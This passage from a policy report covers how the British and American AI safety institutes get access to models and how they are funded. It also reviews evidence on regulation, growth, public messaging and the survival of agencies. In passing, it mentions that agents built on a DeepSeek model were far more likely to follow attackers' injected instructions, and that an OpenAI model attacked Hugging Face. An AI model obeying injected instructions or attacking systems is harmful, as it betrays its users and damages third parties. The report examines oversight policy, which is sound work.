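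Defenders of the voluntary system argue, with some justification, that companies share more when they choose to. AISI saw Mythos before its release, and the American centre received models without safeguards. A company compelled by law might hand over only what the law lists and contest any other request. The argument is strongest on timing, because a regulator whose powers depend on a product's sale usually gets involved only after the product is finished.

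Mythos 5.1 is a useful test of both positions. Anthropic offered it only to American organisations, so it probably wasn't on the European market, and the AI Office would have struggled to demand access to it. A British law modelled on the EU's would have had the same problem. It might even have made things worse by subjecting Anthropic to a British legal demand that conflicted with a White House request. A statute would give Britain more leverage over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

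An institute that loses access to closed models can still test models that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Testers without access would therefore learn roughly what the best models can do in hacking, but about half a year late, when anyone could already download a model with similar abilities. The comparison also doesn't cover how a particular closed model behaves, which was AISI's concern about GPT-6.2 Astra.

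Voluntary access seems to work better than compulsion while everyone is cooperating, but to fail when a government most wants to see a model. A law could cover those cases by, for example, requiring companies to report incidents and to let AISI test any model on sale in Britain, while leaving earlier access voluntary. Companies might then give only the legal minimum. Anthropic's decision to give AISI early access to Mythos and Fable months after its duties under the EU's AI Act had begun is some reassurance. But Anthropic owed those duties to a different authority, and a company might become more guarded with AISI if AISI could also compel it.

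Neither approach deals well with models that companies keep for internal use. According to ai-monitor's account of the November letter, laboratories now use their most capable models for months to help build the next ones before government testers see them. The blog concludes that laws which start at release regulate only the end product. American testers might see such a model if its developer volunteers it, but the 30-day period in the June order is tied to a planned release. An access rule that began when a company first used a model in its own research would better address the problem that AISI's directors described. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and they will show whether Britain intends to ask for such a rule.

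## How much money the institutes get and who controls it

An institute that depends on companies' goodwill needs testers those companies respect, and such testers are expensive to hire. Britain has spent much more on them than the United States has. In both countries, the politicians who set the institute's budget also want AI to produce economic growth.

### Britain's budget since 2023

Sunak's government announced £100 million for the frontier AI taskforce in April 2023 and presented the money as a way to help Britain build and adopt safe AI. It was for all three of the taskforce's jobs, not only testing.

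In the institute's founding paper, ministers promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed that much public money. This was generous for a body with no statutory basis, but the condition made it easy for a future Treasury to drop the commitment.

| Announced | Amount | Years covered | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
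| April 2023 | £100m | Start-up money from 2023 | The taskforce's three jobs |
| November 2023 | The taskforce's 2024–25 funding, repeated annually | To the end of the decade, with conditions | The institute |
| 2025 | £66m a year, as given in the institute's job advertisements | Each year | The institute |
| 24 October 2026 | £120m extra | Not given | Testing, research and technical standards |

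HM Treasury did not say over how many years AISI would receive the £120 million, although the same announcement promised £10 million "per year" for research on AI and jobs. Spread over two years, the money would nearly double the institute's £66 million budget, while over four years it would add about 45%.

The annual figure also leaves out computing. The same job advertisements promised priority use of government computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which AISI would otherwise have to rent.

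### America's ceiling

Congress first set aside money for the American institute in fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023, allowing NIST to spend up to $10 million on it. For fiscal 2025, Biden requested $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work, including the institute, but Congress passed a full-year stopgap law instead.

For fiscal 2026, legislators told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that on the renamed centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. NIST could therefore legally give the centre less than $10 million. The ceiling was the same in 2024, which suggests that dropping "safety" from the name did not affect the centre's funding.

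Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's funding by $17 million, from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the new total as $27 million, probably because it leaves out $0.9 million of routine adjustments to NIST's AI budget. The request would also pay for 34 new posts in NIST's AI work.

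Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 in May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate committee released its version in mid-November, which would keep most civilian research budgets close to their 2026 levels, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A stopgap law was funding agencies until 11 December, normally at the previous year's rate, so the centre was still waiting for its expansion.

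The centre's money comes from the laboratory line in NIST's budget. Gates and Szakal give these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | 2025 law | 2026 law | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| Total without projects chosen by legislators | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| Laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |

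The House committee reversed about half of Trump's cut to NIST's overall budget, but gave the laboratories slightly less than he had requested. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* puts the reduction at $119 million. If the centre got its extra $17 million from this smaller budget, other NIST scientists would lose that money. Trump had already proposed this in his request, with cuts of $28 million to quantum research and $19 million to biotechnology.

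The bill to put the centre into law would not fund it either. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He accepted that nobody yet knew what the centre needed. The committee's chairman also wanted a higher figure but worried that it might endanger the bill.

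### Is the American budget one-eighth of the British one?

In November 2026 an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the American centre's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. AISI's £66 million is worth about $89 million at about $1.34 to the pound, the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million.

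| Comparison | UK, per year | US, per year | UK budget as a multiple of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing UK budget, US legal ceiling | $89m | $10m | 8.9 |
| Existing UK budget, NIST's figure for the centre | $89m | $11m | 8.1 |
| UK extra spread over four years, US 2027 request approved | $129m | $28m | 4.6 |
| UK extra spread over two years, US ceiling unchanged | $169m | $10m | 16.9 |

The Associated Press figure is about right for the existing budgets, but the gap could shrink to less than five times or grow to about seventeen times, depending on decisions that neither government had announced by early December.

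The comparison exaggerates the difference in testing, because the American centre can draw on NIST's laboratories and the National Security Agency's staff. But those staff have other employers and priorities, whereas AISI has its own money to hire people whom AI companies also want.

### Spending on growth

Both governments spend far more on developing and using AI than on their institutes. The UK's AI Hardware Plan is worth £1.1 billion, about 17 times AISI's existing annual budget. Of this, £750 million is for a national supercomputer, including £150 million promised in advance for new kinds of chip. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times the American centre's current annual ceiling.

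These ratios are crude because the growth money covers several years and includes equipment, which costs more than staff. Researchers will also use some of the computers for safety work. Headlines can also overstate how much of the money is for AI. Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK’s position as AI world leader* reported a £2.5 billion package for AI and quantum technology from Rachel Reeves, then chancellor. Government Technology's *UK aims to win AI adoption race* shows that £2 billion of it was for quantum. The rest was a £500 million AI fund, reported in LBC's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to ‘come to the UK’*.

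By contrast, EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) put the listed spending in the October 2026 package at £621 million and classed two-thirds of it as security. AISI's £120 million was twice the extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies. A government that argues for security on growth grounds can therefore spend more on security than on companies, at least in one budget. The categories overlap, though, because the security total includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber-security firms.

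### Who has to be convinced

In the United States, NIST's argument for testing goes through the Commerce Department and the White House budget office before Congress sees it. Each office aligns NIST's budget request with the administration's priorities. The House and Senate then write separate bills and reconcile them. In June 2026, NIST officials were preparing for fiscal 2028 while Congress was still working on 2027, so the officials had to guess what would persuade the administration more than a year ahead.

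The 2027 request presents the expansion of NIST's centre as a way to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The detailed plan is much closer to the old institute's work. According to the House Science Committee, about $11 million would go to evaluating AI systems from any country, including their vulnerabilities and the national security threats they pose. Another $5 million would pay for research on frontier models and for publishing evaluations of them, which the centre had stopped doing by August.

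NIST tied the $5 million to "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", which gives the testers something to promote. In the two-task model, this raises the reward for one kind of result, and a centre that has to ask for money again next year has good reason to take that into account.

Supporters outside government now make the same argument. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 25 other organisations, several of which work on AI safety, asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and the centre. Their letter refers to America's "edge", its technological leadership and the president's AI Action Plan (ARI, 2026). It mentions "safeguarding the public from harm" once, alongside continued innovation. The signatories may have thought safety was the stronger reason but emphasised American leadership because they were writing to a Republican-led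 committee.

Being part of NIST both helps and hurts the centre. NIST's mission is "to promote U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness", so growth arguments suit the agency, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies its research spending in these terms. Legislators of both parties also like the agency. But the centre's $10 million is only about 1.2% of the laboratory budget, so when NIST's managers have to defend the whole agency, they have larger programmes to protect.

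Those larger programmes also have local supporters. Trump wanted to close the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million network that helps small manufacturers. For 2026 Congress kept its funding and barred any reduction in the number of its centres. Legislators also put $663 million into NIST's 2026 budget for projects they had chosen themselves, 66 times the AI centre's funding ceiling. Members of Congress can visit a new laboratory or factory in their districts, but the benefits of catching a dangerous AI model aren't tied to any one district.

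In Britain, the Treasury and a handful of ministers can agree on several years of funding, and Parliament rarely changes the result. This made the funding promise to 2030 possible, but it leaves AISI with few defenders if those ministers lose interest. The Treasury expects departments to set out the costs and benefits of their proposals. Officials can't easily put a value on preventing a cyber-attack, so they have an incentive to promise investor confidence and wider use of AI.

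### The Environmental Protection Agency's cuts

The EPA has faced two attempts to cut it on economic grounds. The first came under Ronald Reagan, who took office in 1981 with an economic recovery programme that included less regulation. The EPA's administrator, Anne Gorsuch, supported the cuts. The agency's staff fell from 13,078 in 1980 to 10,832 in 1983, a 17% drop. Staff numbers are a better measure of the cuts than the total budget, because grants for building sewage works dominated the budget in those years.

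Gorsuch resigned in March 1983 after a dispute with Congress over documents about toxic waste sites. EPA staff numbers started to rise the next year and passed their 1980 level in 1987. The recovery was only partial, because Congress had meanwhile given the agency much more work, especially on hazardous waste. The scandal also did a lot to reverse the cuts, without anyone having to show that environmental protection was good for growth.

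Trump proposed a much deeper cut to EPA for fiscal 2026, from about $9.1 billion to $4.2 billion, or 54%. Congress gave the agency about $8.8 billion, a cut of less than 4%. The package of bills that funded both EPA and NIST passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. For 2027, Trump again proposed deep cuts at nearly every civilian research agency.

NIST is a useful comparison because legislators value it for competitiveness. MeriTalk reported that Trump wanted to cut its funding by $325 million for 2026, which was about 28%. A mission to promote industry therefore didn't protect NIST from a large proposed cut, though EPA faced one twice as deep. The Senate Appropriations Committee presented the final law as a rejection of the administration's plans for NIST, and the agency's total funding rose by 60%. Nearly all of the increase was for projects chosen by legislators. Without those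 projects, NIST's funding rose by 2.3%, and funding for its laboratories fell by 1.6%.

In the end, Congress treated the competitiveness agency slightly better than the protection agency, but the difference is too small to attribute to how either agency described itself. Legislators seem to have resisted big cuts to established agencies, whatever their purpose.

Money from Congress also doesn't guarantee staff. In July 2025, before Congress had decided the 2026 budget, EPA announced that it was closing its research office and cutting its workforce to 12,448, from 16,155 that January. In the 2026 law, Congress told NIST and the other agencies funded by the same bill to give 45 days' notice before cutting staff, and not to move money between programmes without permission. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the Senate's 2027 bills add more reporting rules because agencies had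 delayed, redirected or failed to spend money. A budget line for AI testing would need the same protection.

### Charging the companies

Fees can avoid some of these fights. When Congress revised American chemical law in 2016, it let EPA charge companies enough to cover about a quarter of the cost of the main parts of the programme. Before that, EPA could charge at most $2,500 to review a new chemical. Under its 2024 rule, it charges $37,000 for that review and about $4.3 million, which manufacturers can split, to evaluate the risks of a chemical already on the market. EPA expected to collect about $37 million a year.

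EPA can collect these fees only if the programme's ordinary funding is at least as high as it was in 2014, so legislators can't simply replace public money with industry money. Congress also limited the power to ten years, ending in September 2026. Congress had still not passed its wider revision of the Act that November, so EPA could have kept the fees only through a separate extension, for example in a stopgap spending law. Whenever a fee needs renewing, companies get a chance to bargain over the rules as well.

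Another difficulty is that fee income depends on the number of applications, while the work of checking them can continue for decades. Companies paid the European Chemicals Agency to register their chemicals under REACH, and the money from the first big deadline in 2010 let the agency do its REACH work without a subsidy for several years. Registrations fell sharply after the last deadline in 2018, but the agency still had thousands of files to check, so it needed more money from the EU budget.

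Companies could easily afford a fee for AI testing. If the five developers with American testing agreements split the centre's requested $28 million equally, each would pay $5.6 million a year, not much more than EPA charges to evaluate one chemical. But testing is voluntary, so a fee would penalise the companies that cooperate, and a developer that disliked it could stop submitting models. A fee would make sense only if a law also required testing, or if every developer above a certain size had to pay whether or not it submitted a model.

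Fees would also tie the institute's income to very few companies. EPA can lose one chemical manufacturer with little effect on its budget, but an institute funded equally by five developers would lose a fifth of its fees if one left the market. Critics of the nuclear regulator's hourly charges say they reward slow reviews. A flat annual charge would avoid that problem, but the institute would still depend on a few companies.

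### Contributions in kind

Companies can also contribute without paying cash. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from two companies. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and the British company Basecamp Research will provide its biology models and expertise.

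The lab would probably have to buy access to frontier models anyway, so the credits let it spend more of its public money on scientists and equipment. It also gets early use of models that a small non-profit might struggle to obtain.

But the £200 million is worth less than the same amount in cash. Companies usually count credits at the price customers pay, which may be well above what it costs to supply them. The lab can't pay salaries with credits or spend OpenAI's credits with a competitor. Its researchers will build their software around particular companies' models, so switching will get harder each year. When the credits run out, the government will have to pay the companies' prices or rebuild the work. Adan and colleagues saw a similar problem among African evaluation projects that relied on free credits.

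Access to models is also less secure than money. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, when the White House wanted American testing to come first. If Washington made the same request about a model the lab was using, the British government could do little. The lab could reduce this risk by using several suppliers and running some of its work on models it can download.

A conflict of interest is less serious at the lab than it would be at AISI, because the lab's job is to find pathogens and help develop treatments, not to judge whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safe. But AISI has also accepted company support for the Alignment Project, a fund that gives grants to outside researchers. Amazon's cloud business offered computing credits when the project started in 2025, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million in 2026. Both contributions are small compared with AISI's own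 budget, and neither pays for tests of the donors' models.

AISI depends on companies much more heavily for early access to their models. That access appears in no budget, and more money from the Treasury couldn't replace it.

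## Whether the claim that safety supports growth is true, and whether it persuades people

Officials who ask a finance ministry to fund AI testing have good reason to promise growth in return. They usually treat two claims as one: that safety work helps an economy grow, and that saying so wins support for the work. Either could be true without the other. Economists have studied the first for decades by examining the effects of environmental rules, and political scientists have tested the second mostly on climate policy and, more recently, on AI.

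### Environmental rules, jobs and productivity

Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, made the best-known case that environmental protection can pay for itself. They argued that economists overestimated the cost of environmental rules by ignoring what companies learn while complying. A well-designed standard can push a company to find savings it had overlooked, and these "innovation offsets" may cover part of the cost or exceed it. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013) quotes their reasons, including that rules alert companies to waste and make investing in cleaner methods less risky.

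Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same journal that the savings were tiny. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* gives their figures for the United States in 1992: $102 billion spent on controlling pollution, and less than $2 billion in offsetting savings. The official count probably leaves out some savings, because a company that redesigns a factory may not record them as the result of a rule, but the omissions would have to be very large to close a gap of fifty to one. Later research gives more support to Porter's idea that regulation prompts innovation than to the bolder idea that it makes companies more productive overall.

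The evidence on jobs depends a lot on what researchers compare. In *Jobs vs. The Environment*, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2000) studied four heavily polluting industries: paper, plastics, oil refining, and iron and steel. They measured whole industries, so they could account for work moving between plants. Each extra $1 million of environmental spending came with an average gain of 1.5 jobs, which was within the margin of error. In plastics the gain was 6.9 jobs, perhaps because controlling pollution there takes more labour.

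That result has not held up very well. A 2013 working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau extended the method to more industries and years, and its estimates varied widely, with many showing implausibly large gains. Another Census Bureau paper found that employment fell by about 3% to 7% at some of the plants covered by a single environmental rule.

Under the Clean Air Act, polluting factories face stricter rules in "nonattainment" counties, where the air breaches national limits. Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* uses 1.75 million plant-level observations to estimate that these counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to counties with cleaner air. That is roughly 3% of American manufacturing jobs at the time.

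Greenstone's figure is the loss of jobs in dirty counties relative to clean ones. If a steel company closes a plant in a dirty county and opens one of the same size in a clean county, the relative loss is twice the number of jobs that moved. In the extreme case, about 295,000 jobs moving from dirty to clean counties could produce the whole figure with no national loss.

Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, redid the comparison with EPA's official list of nonattainment counties, because Greenstone had inferred the early list from air monitors. In 1972 EPA judged whole regions, so 2,069 counties officially had too many particles in the air. From 1978 it judged each county separately, and the number fell to 433. Congress had also tightened the rules for new factories in nonattainment counties.

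Before 1978, the official nonattainment label had no significant effect on jobs in polluting industries, but it had no significant effect on particle levels either. Afterwards, particle levels fell by 6 to 7 micrograms per cubic metre more in the nonattainment counties, which also lost about 500,000 jobs relative to the others by 1988.

Even when jobs only move, the people who held them can lose a lot. *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation* (Walker, 2012) used linked worker-employer records to follow people affected by the 1990 amendments to the Act. According to a summary by the labour economics institute IZA, average earnings in the newly regulated industries fell by more than 5% over three years and began to recover only after about five. The total loss per worker equalled 20% of pre-regulation earnings. IZA adds that these costs are small compared with the health benefits.

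Environmental rules therefore seem to have moved more jobs than they destroyed, which fits the theory reviewed by the OECD that such rules have no long-run effect on employment. The rules were worth having because people breathed cleaner air. That is a strong reason for protection, but it doesn't show that protection raises growth.

### Does testing make people use AI?

Porter expected savings inside the regulated company, whereas the British Treasury expects AI testing to make investors and customers more confident. This is plausible, because a hospital that can't judge for itself whether an AI system is safe may put off buying one, and a trustworthy outside test could give it the answer. American chemical companies backed a stronger law in 2016 partly for a similar reason, to reassure their customers.

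There is little evidence that safety supports growth in AI. The environmental studies can't provide it, because a factory's customers don't usually suffer from its smoke and so have little reason to pay more when the smoke stops. Convincing evidence would show that businesses adopt models faster after an institute publishes test results for them than they adopt similar models that no institute has tested. Even that comparison would be difficult, because institutes choose the most capable models, which tend to sell well anyway.

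Good testing could also reduce the use of a particular product. The American centre found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were far more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents built on American models. A business that dropped the DeepSeek model because of this finding would have made good use of the test, even if it bought no replacement.

Distrust doesn't seem to stop people trying AI. *UK Compass*, a report by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights on a survey of British adults in December 2025, found 69% concerned about the future of AI and only 19% excited. Yet 57% of White British respondents and 80% of ethnic minority respondents had used AI tools. But asking a chatbot a question is a much smaller commitment than letting software handle medical records, so confidence may matter more for the large purchases that ministers have in mind.

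Polling on data centres offers some indirect support for the claim that safety supports growth. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters about data centres in their area. Given a choice between a ban and a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the data centre came with "guardrails", 38% chose the ban and 47% would allow the data centre. If local officials follow such opinion, safety rules could help companies build.

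But these are answers to an online poll, not planning decisions. The guardrails also included job protections such as retraining, so some respondents may have welcomed those more than the safety rules. Climate policy researchers have spent years trying to separate the two.

### Pairing climate policy with jobs

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, varied only the reason given for cutting emissions. In two survey experiments with 1,664 people in total, participants read one of four justifications: reducing climate risk, economic benefits, stronger communities or better health (Vox, 2016). The alternatives to climate risk had no consistent effect on three measures of willingness to support action, even among people sceptical about climate change. Bernauer and McGrath concluded that campaigners might as well keep talking mainly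 about climate risk.

The results are evidence against large gains from rewording, but the experiments were probably too small to detect modest effects. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each group had about 200 people, and two groups would need to differ by around ten percentage points on a yes-or-no question for the difference to be statistically significant.

*Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) reports a series of experiments that changed the policy itself, presenting Americans with climate measures combined with economic and social programmes like those proposed in the Green New Deal. According to the Climate Advocacy Lab, adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionised clean energy jobs raised support by 6 to 14 points compared with packages that had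 no economic policy.

Both results can be right. Telling people that a carbon rule is good for the economy doesn't change the rule, and they may not believe the claim, whereas adding a guaranteed job gives them something extra. Support for the combined package may also reflect the job more than the carbon rule, because people can dislike the rule and still accept it to get the job.

Adding a benefit doesn't always raise support. Anthropocene Magazine's *When it comes to climate action beware the policy bundle* (2024) describes a later experiment in which researchers asked 2,521 American adults about four climate policies, either alone or paired with infrastructure spending, economic redistribution, social justice measures or a pause on new environmental regulations. No pairing significantly raised support, and the researchers warned that some could lower it. The pause on regulation most resembles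 the American government's approach to AI, which presents security testing alongside deregulation.

An AI institute could change only its wording, by describing the same tests as good for investment, or it could offer a real benefit, such as free security checks for small businesses or the retraining in the data-centre poll. The climate experiments give some reason to expect more from offering a benefit, if people want it.

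### Experiments with messages about AI

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested messages about AI on much bigger groups than Bernauer and McGrath's and found small effects. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, some of whom read a statement about AI, automation and jobs by one of three fictional politicians. The optimistic politician promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

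| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene (64% with no statement) | Change in share willing to sign a petition (45% with no statement) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The balanced statement comes closest to a government saying it will both promote AI and protect people from it. It increased support for government action but made people less willing to act themselves. That might suit ministers who want quiet approval, but it should worry campaigners who want voters to press for a stronger institute.

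All the effects on policy preferences had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. But people hear a government's message many times, so a survey in which they read it once may understate the effect of repetition.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports another experiment, in which 2,142 Americans saw either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. Here too, the positive messages lowered support for regulation. They also raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. Environmental effects are some way from AI testing, but the two experiments point to the same risk for an institute. A minister who justifies testing by describing how much good AI will do may persuade people that they need less testing.

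Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would run them, and whether they were national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other two features. The gap was widest in Britain, Germany and the United States, smaller in India, and not statistically significant in China.

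Every proposal in that experiment aimed at either safety or growth, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a government that says the two go together. The AI Policy Institute's poll can't show this either. In that poll, 69% of voters preferred a focus on safety review and 19% a focus on AI's opportunities, and about two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans would authorise the federal AI testing office. Both the experiment and the poll suggest that a government doesn't need to mention growth to make safety popular.

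Republicans and Democrats responded differently to security wording. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support national-security testing of the most capable models (65% to 56%), but 72% of each party supported mandatory safety testing before release. The questions described different proposals, so wording alone may not explain why the parties differed on one and not the other.

Jobs are a risky subject for a government promoting AI, because they can also be a compelling reason for caution. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages about AI's dangers, picking the most and least compelling from four at a time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst. The researchers want to mobilise the public against AI risks, and they measured which messages people found compelling,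 not whether the messages changed anyone's view of a policy.

*UK Compass* found a similar split in Britain. The public saw AI as more positive than negative for economic growth, one of only five such areas out of eighteen, but 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and only 10% expected it to create them. The public may therefore believe a minister who promises growth but not one who promises jobs. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 56% of Americans distrusted leaders who say AI will bring productivity gains for everyone, and 36% trusted them.

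The format of a test also affects its result. When British participants rated five policy messages moment by moment, messages that offered a hopeful vision without naming an actor or a plan scored well at first, but their scores fell sharply once people thought them over. In the United States, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that an argument for guardrails worked with conservative and liberal men and women. The argument started with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, and ended with possible catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure how common a reaction is, but this argument evidently worked without promising growth.

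People can value leadership in AI and still rank it below safety when a pollster makes them choose. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public's view broadly matches the White House's account of a race with China. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A government that says testing helps the country stay ahead doesn't ask people to choose between the two, so polls that force the choice provide little evidence of whether that argument works.

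### What surveys can't show about ministers and companies

Voters may not be the main audience for the growth argument. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public pays little attention, officials and organised interests mostly decide policy. The experiments weren't designed to test what persuades those groups.

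Survey participants read one message, hear no counterargument, and face no consequences for their answer. A finance official has to weigh spending on AI testing against a hospital or a tax cut, and has colleagues whose job is to find weaknesses in the case. A growth argument that does not persuade the public might still succeed with finance officials because it fits the form they have to fill in, and one that voters like might fail with them for lack of numbers.

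Studies of people closer to power give only hints. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Ministers and senior officials mostly come from this group, so growth arguments might persuade them more than the general public, but very few people in the group hold such posts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of policymakers from 2022 and 2023. However, local officials don't set the budgets of national AI institutes, and both surveys are older than most of the institutes.

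Researchers could get better evidence of which argument persuades legislators by sending their offices letters that ask for the same funding, randomly assigning each letter a safety or growth argument, and comparing the replies. This would work less well for finance ministries, where a handful of people make the decision. Campaigners such as the groups that wrote to House appropriators in April 2026 seem to have chosen their arguments without such evidence.

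Companies are even harder to study this way, because a developer deciding whether to share a model also considers its rivals, its legal position and its relations with governments. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, British ministers had been describing the institute's work as supporting growth for more than a year and a half.

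## What helps an institute survive a change of government

After a change of government, an AI safety institute has to win over new ministers, who may see it as the last government's project. Many older public bodies have been in the same position, and political scientists have counted how many lasted and tried to work out what protected those that did.

### How often agencies close

US federal agencies close more often than their reputation for permanence suggests. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, listed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them, or 59%, had closed by the end of 1997. An earlier study by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman (1976) found that only 27 of 421 American agencies had disappeared. But Kaufman looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that the government had created and closed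 in between.

Lewis then estimated what changes an agency's hazard rate, which is its chance of closing in a given year if it has lasted until then. He used a Cox model, which compares agencies that closed at a certain age with others that survived past that age. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive decision. The risk rose by about two-thirds when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded. It roughly doubled when one party controlled both the White House and Congress, because the agency's defenders then had no branch of government from which to protect it.

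These results give a rough idea of the danger the American institute faced in January 2025. The Biden administration created it when Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate. After the 2024 election, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers. The table multiplies together the separate effects estimated in Lewis's second model.

| Change in January 2025 | Yearly risk of closure multiplied by |
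|---|---|
| President from the other party | 1.5 |
| One party controls the White House and Congress | 1.75 |
| A Republican president, whoever created the agency | 1.5 |
| All three together | 3.9 |
| All three, if a statute had created the institute | 2.0 |

So the institute's risk was about four times what it had been a year earlier, and a statute would have halved it. This calculation is crude because Lewis studied agencies from another era. He also left out research institutions and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual, so he might not have counted the institute.

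Individual programmes are vulnerable too. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were in more danger once the party balance in Congress had shifted from what it was when they were created. This finding may fit the American centre better than Lewis's, because appropriators treat the centre as one small item in NIST's budget.

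### Which protections lengthen an agency's life

A president who dislikes an agency's work can change it through orders, reorganisations, budget reviews, appointments and dismissals. Congress can design the agency to block each of these. Lewis (2004) argues in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that agencies protected this way stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. Congress's views also change more slowly than presidents do.

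Lewis tested this with a model of how long agencies last. In it, the natural logarithm of an agency's lifetime is 2.26, plus a number for each feature the agency has, plus a random error. An agency with none of the features has a median lifetime of e^2.26, or 9.6 years. Each feature multiplies that median by a fixed factor.

| Feature | Number in the model | Median lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
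| Created by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Limit on how many leaders can come from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Outside normal White House budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Regulatory work | 0.94 | 2.6 |

A statute alone raises the median lifetime from 9.6 years to 15.6, but control over the budget and appointments seems to matter more. The American institute had none of these features when Trump returned to office.

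Fixed terms and party limits don't make an agency any harder to abolish, but agencies that had them still lasted longer. Lewis takes this as support for his view that Congress protects agencies whose work it likes. But he assumed that protected agencies do work closer to what Congress wants, and he had no way to measure this. Many agencies also have several protections at once, which makes the estimate for each protection uncertain. The estimate for fixed terms is the weakest.

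### Does a change of party matter in Britain?

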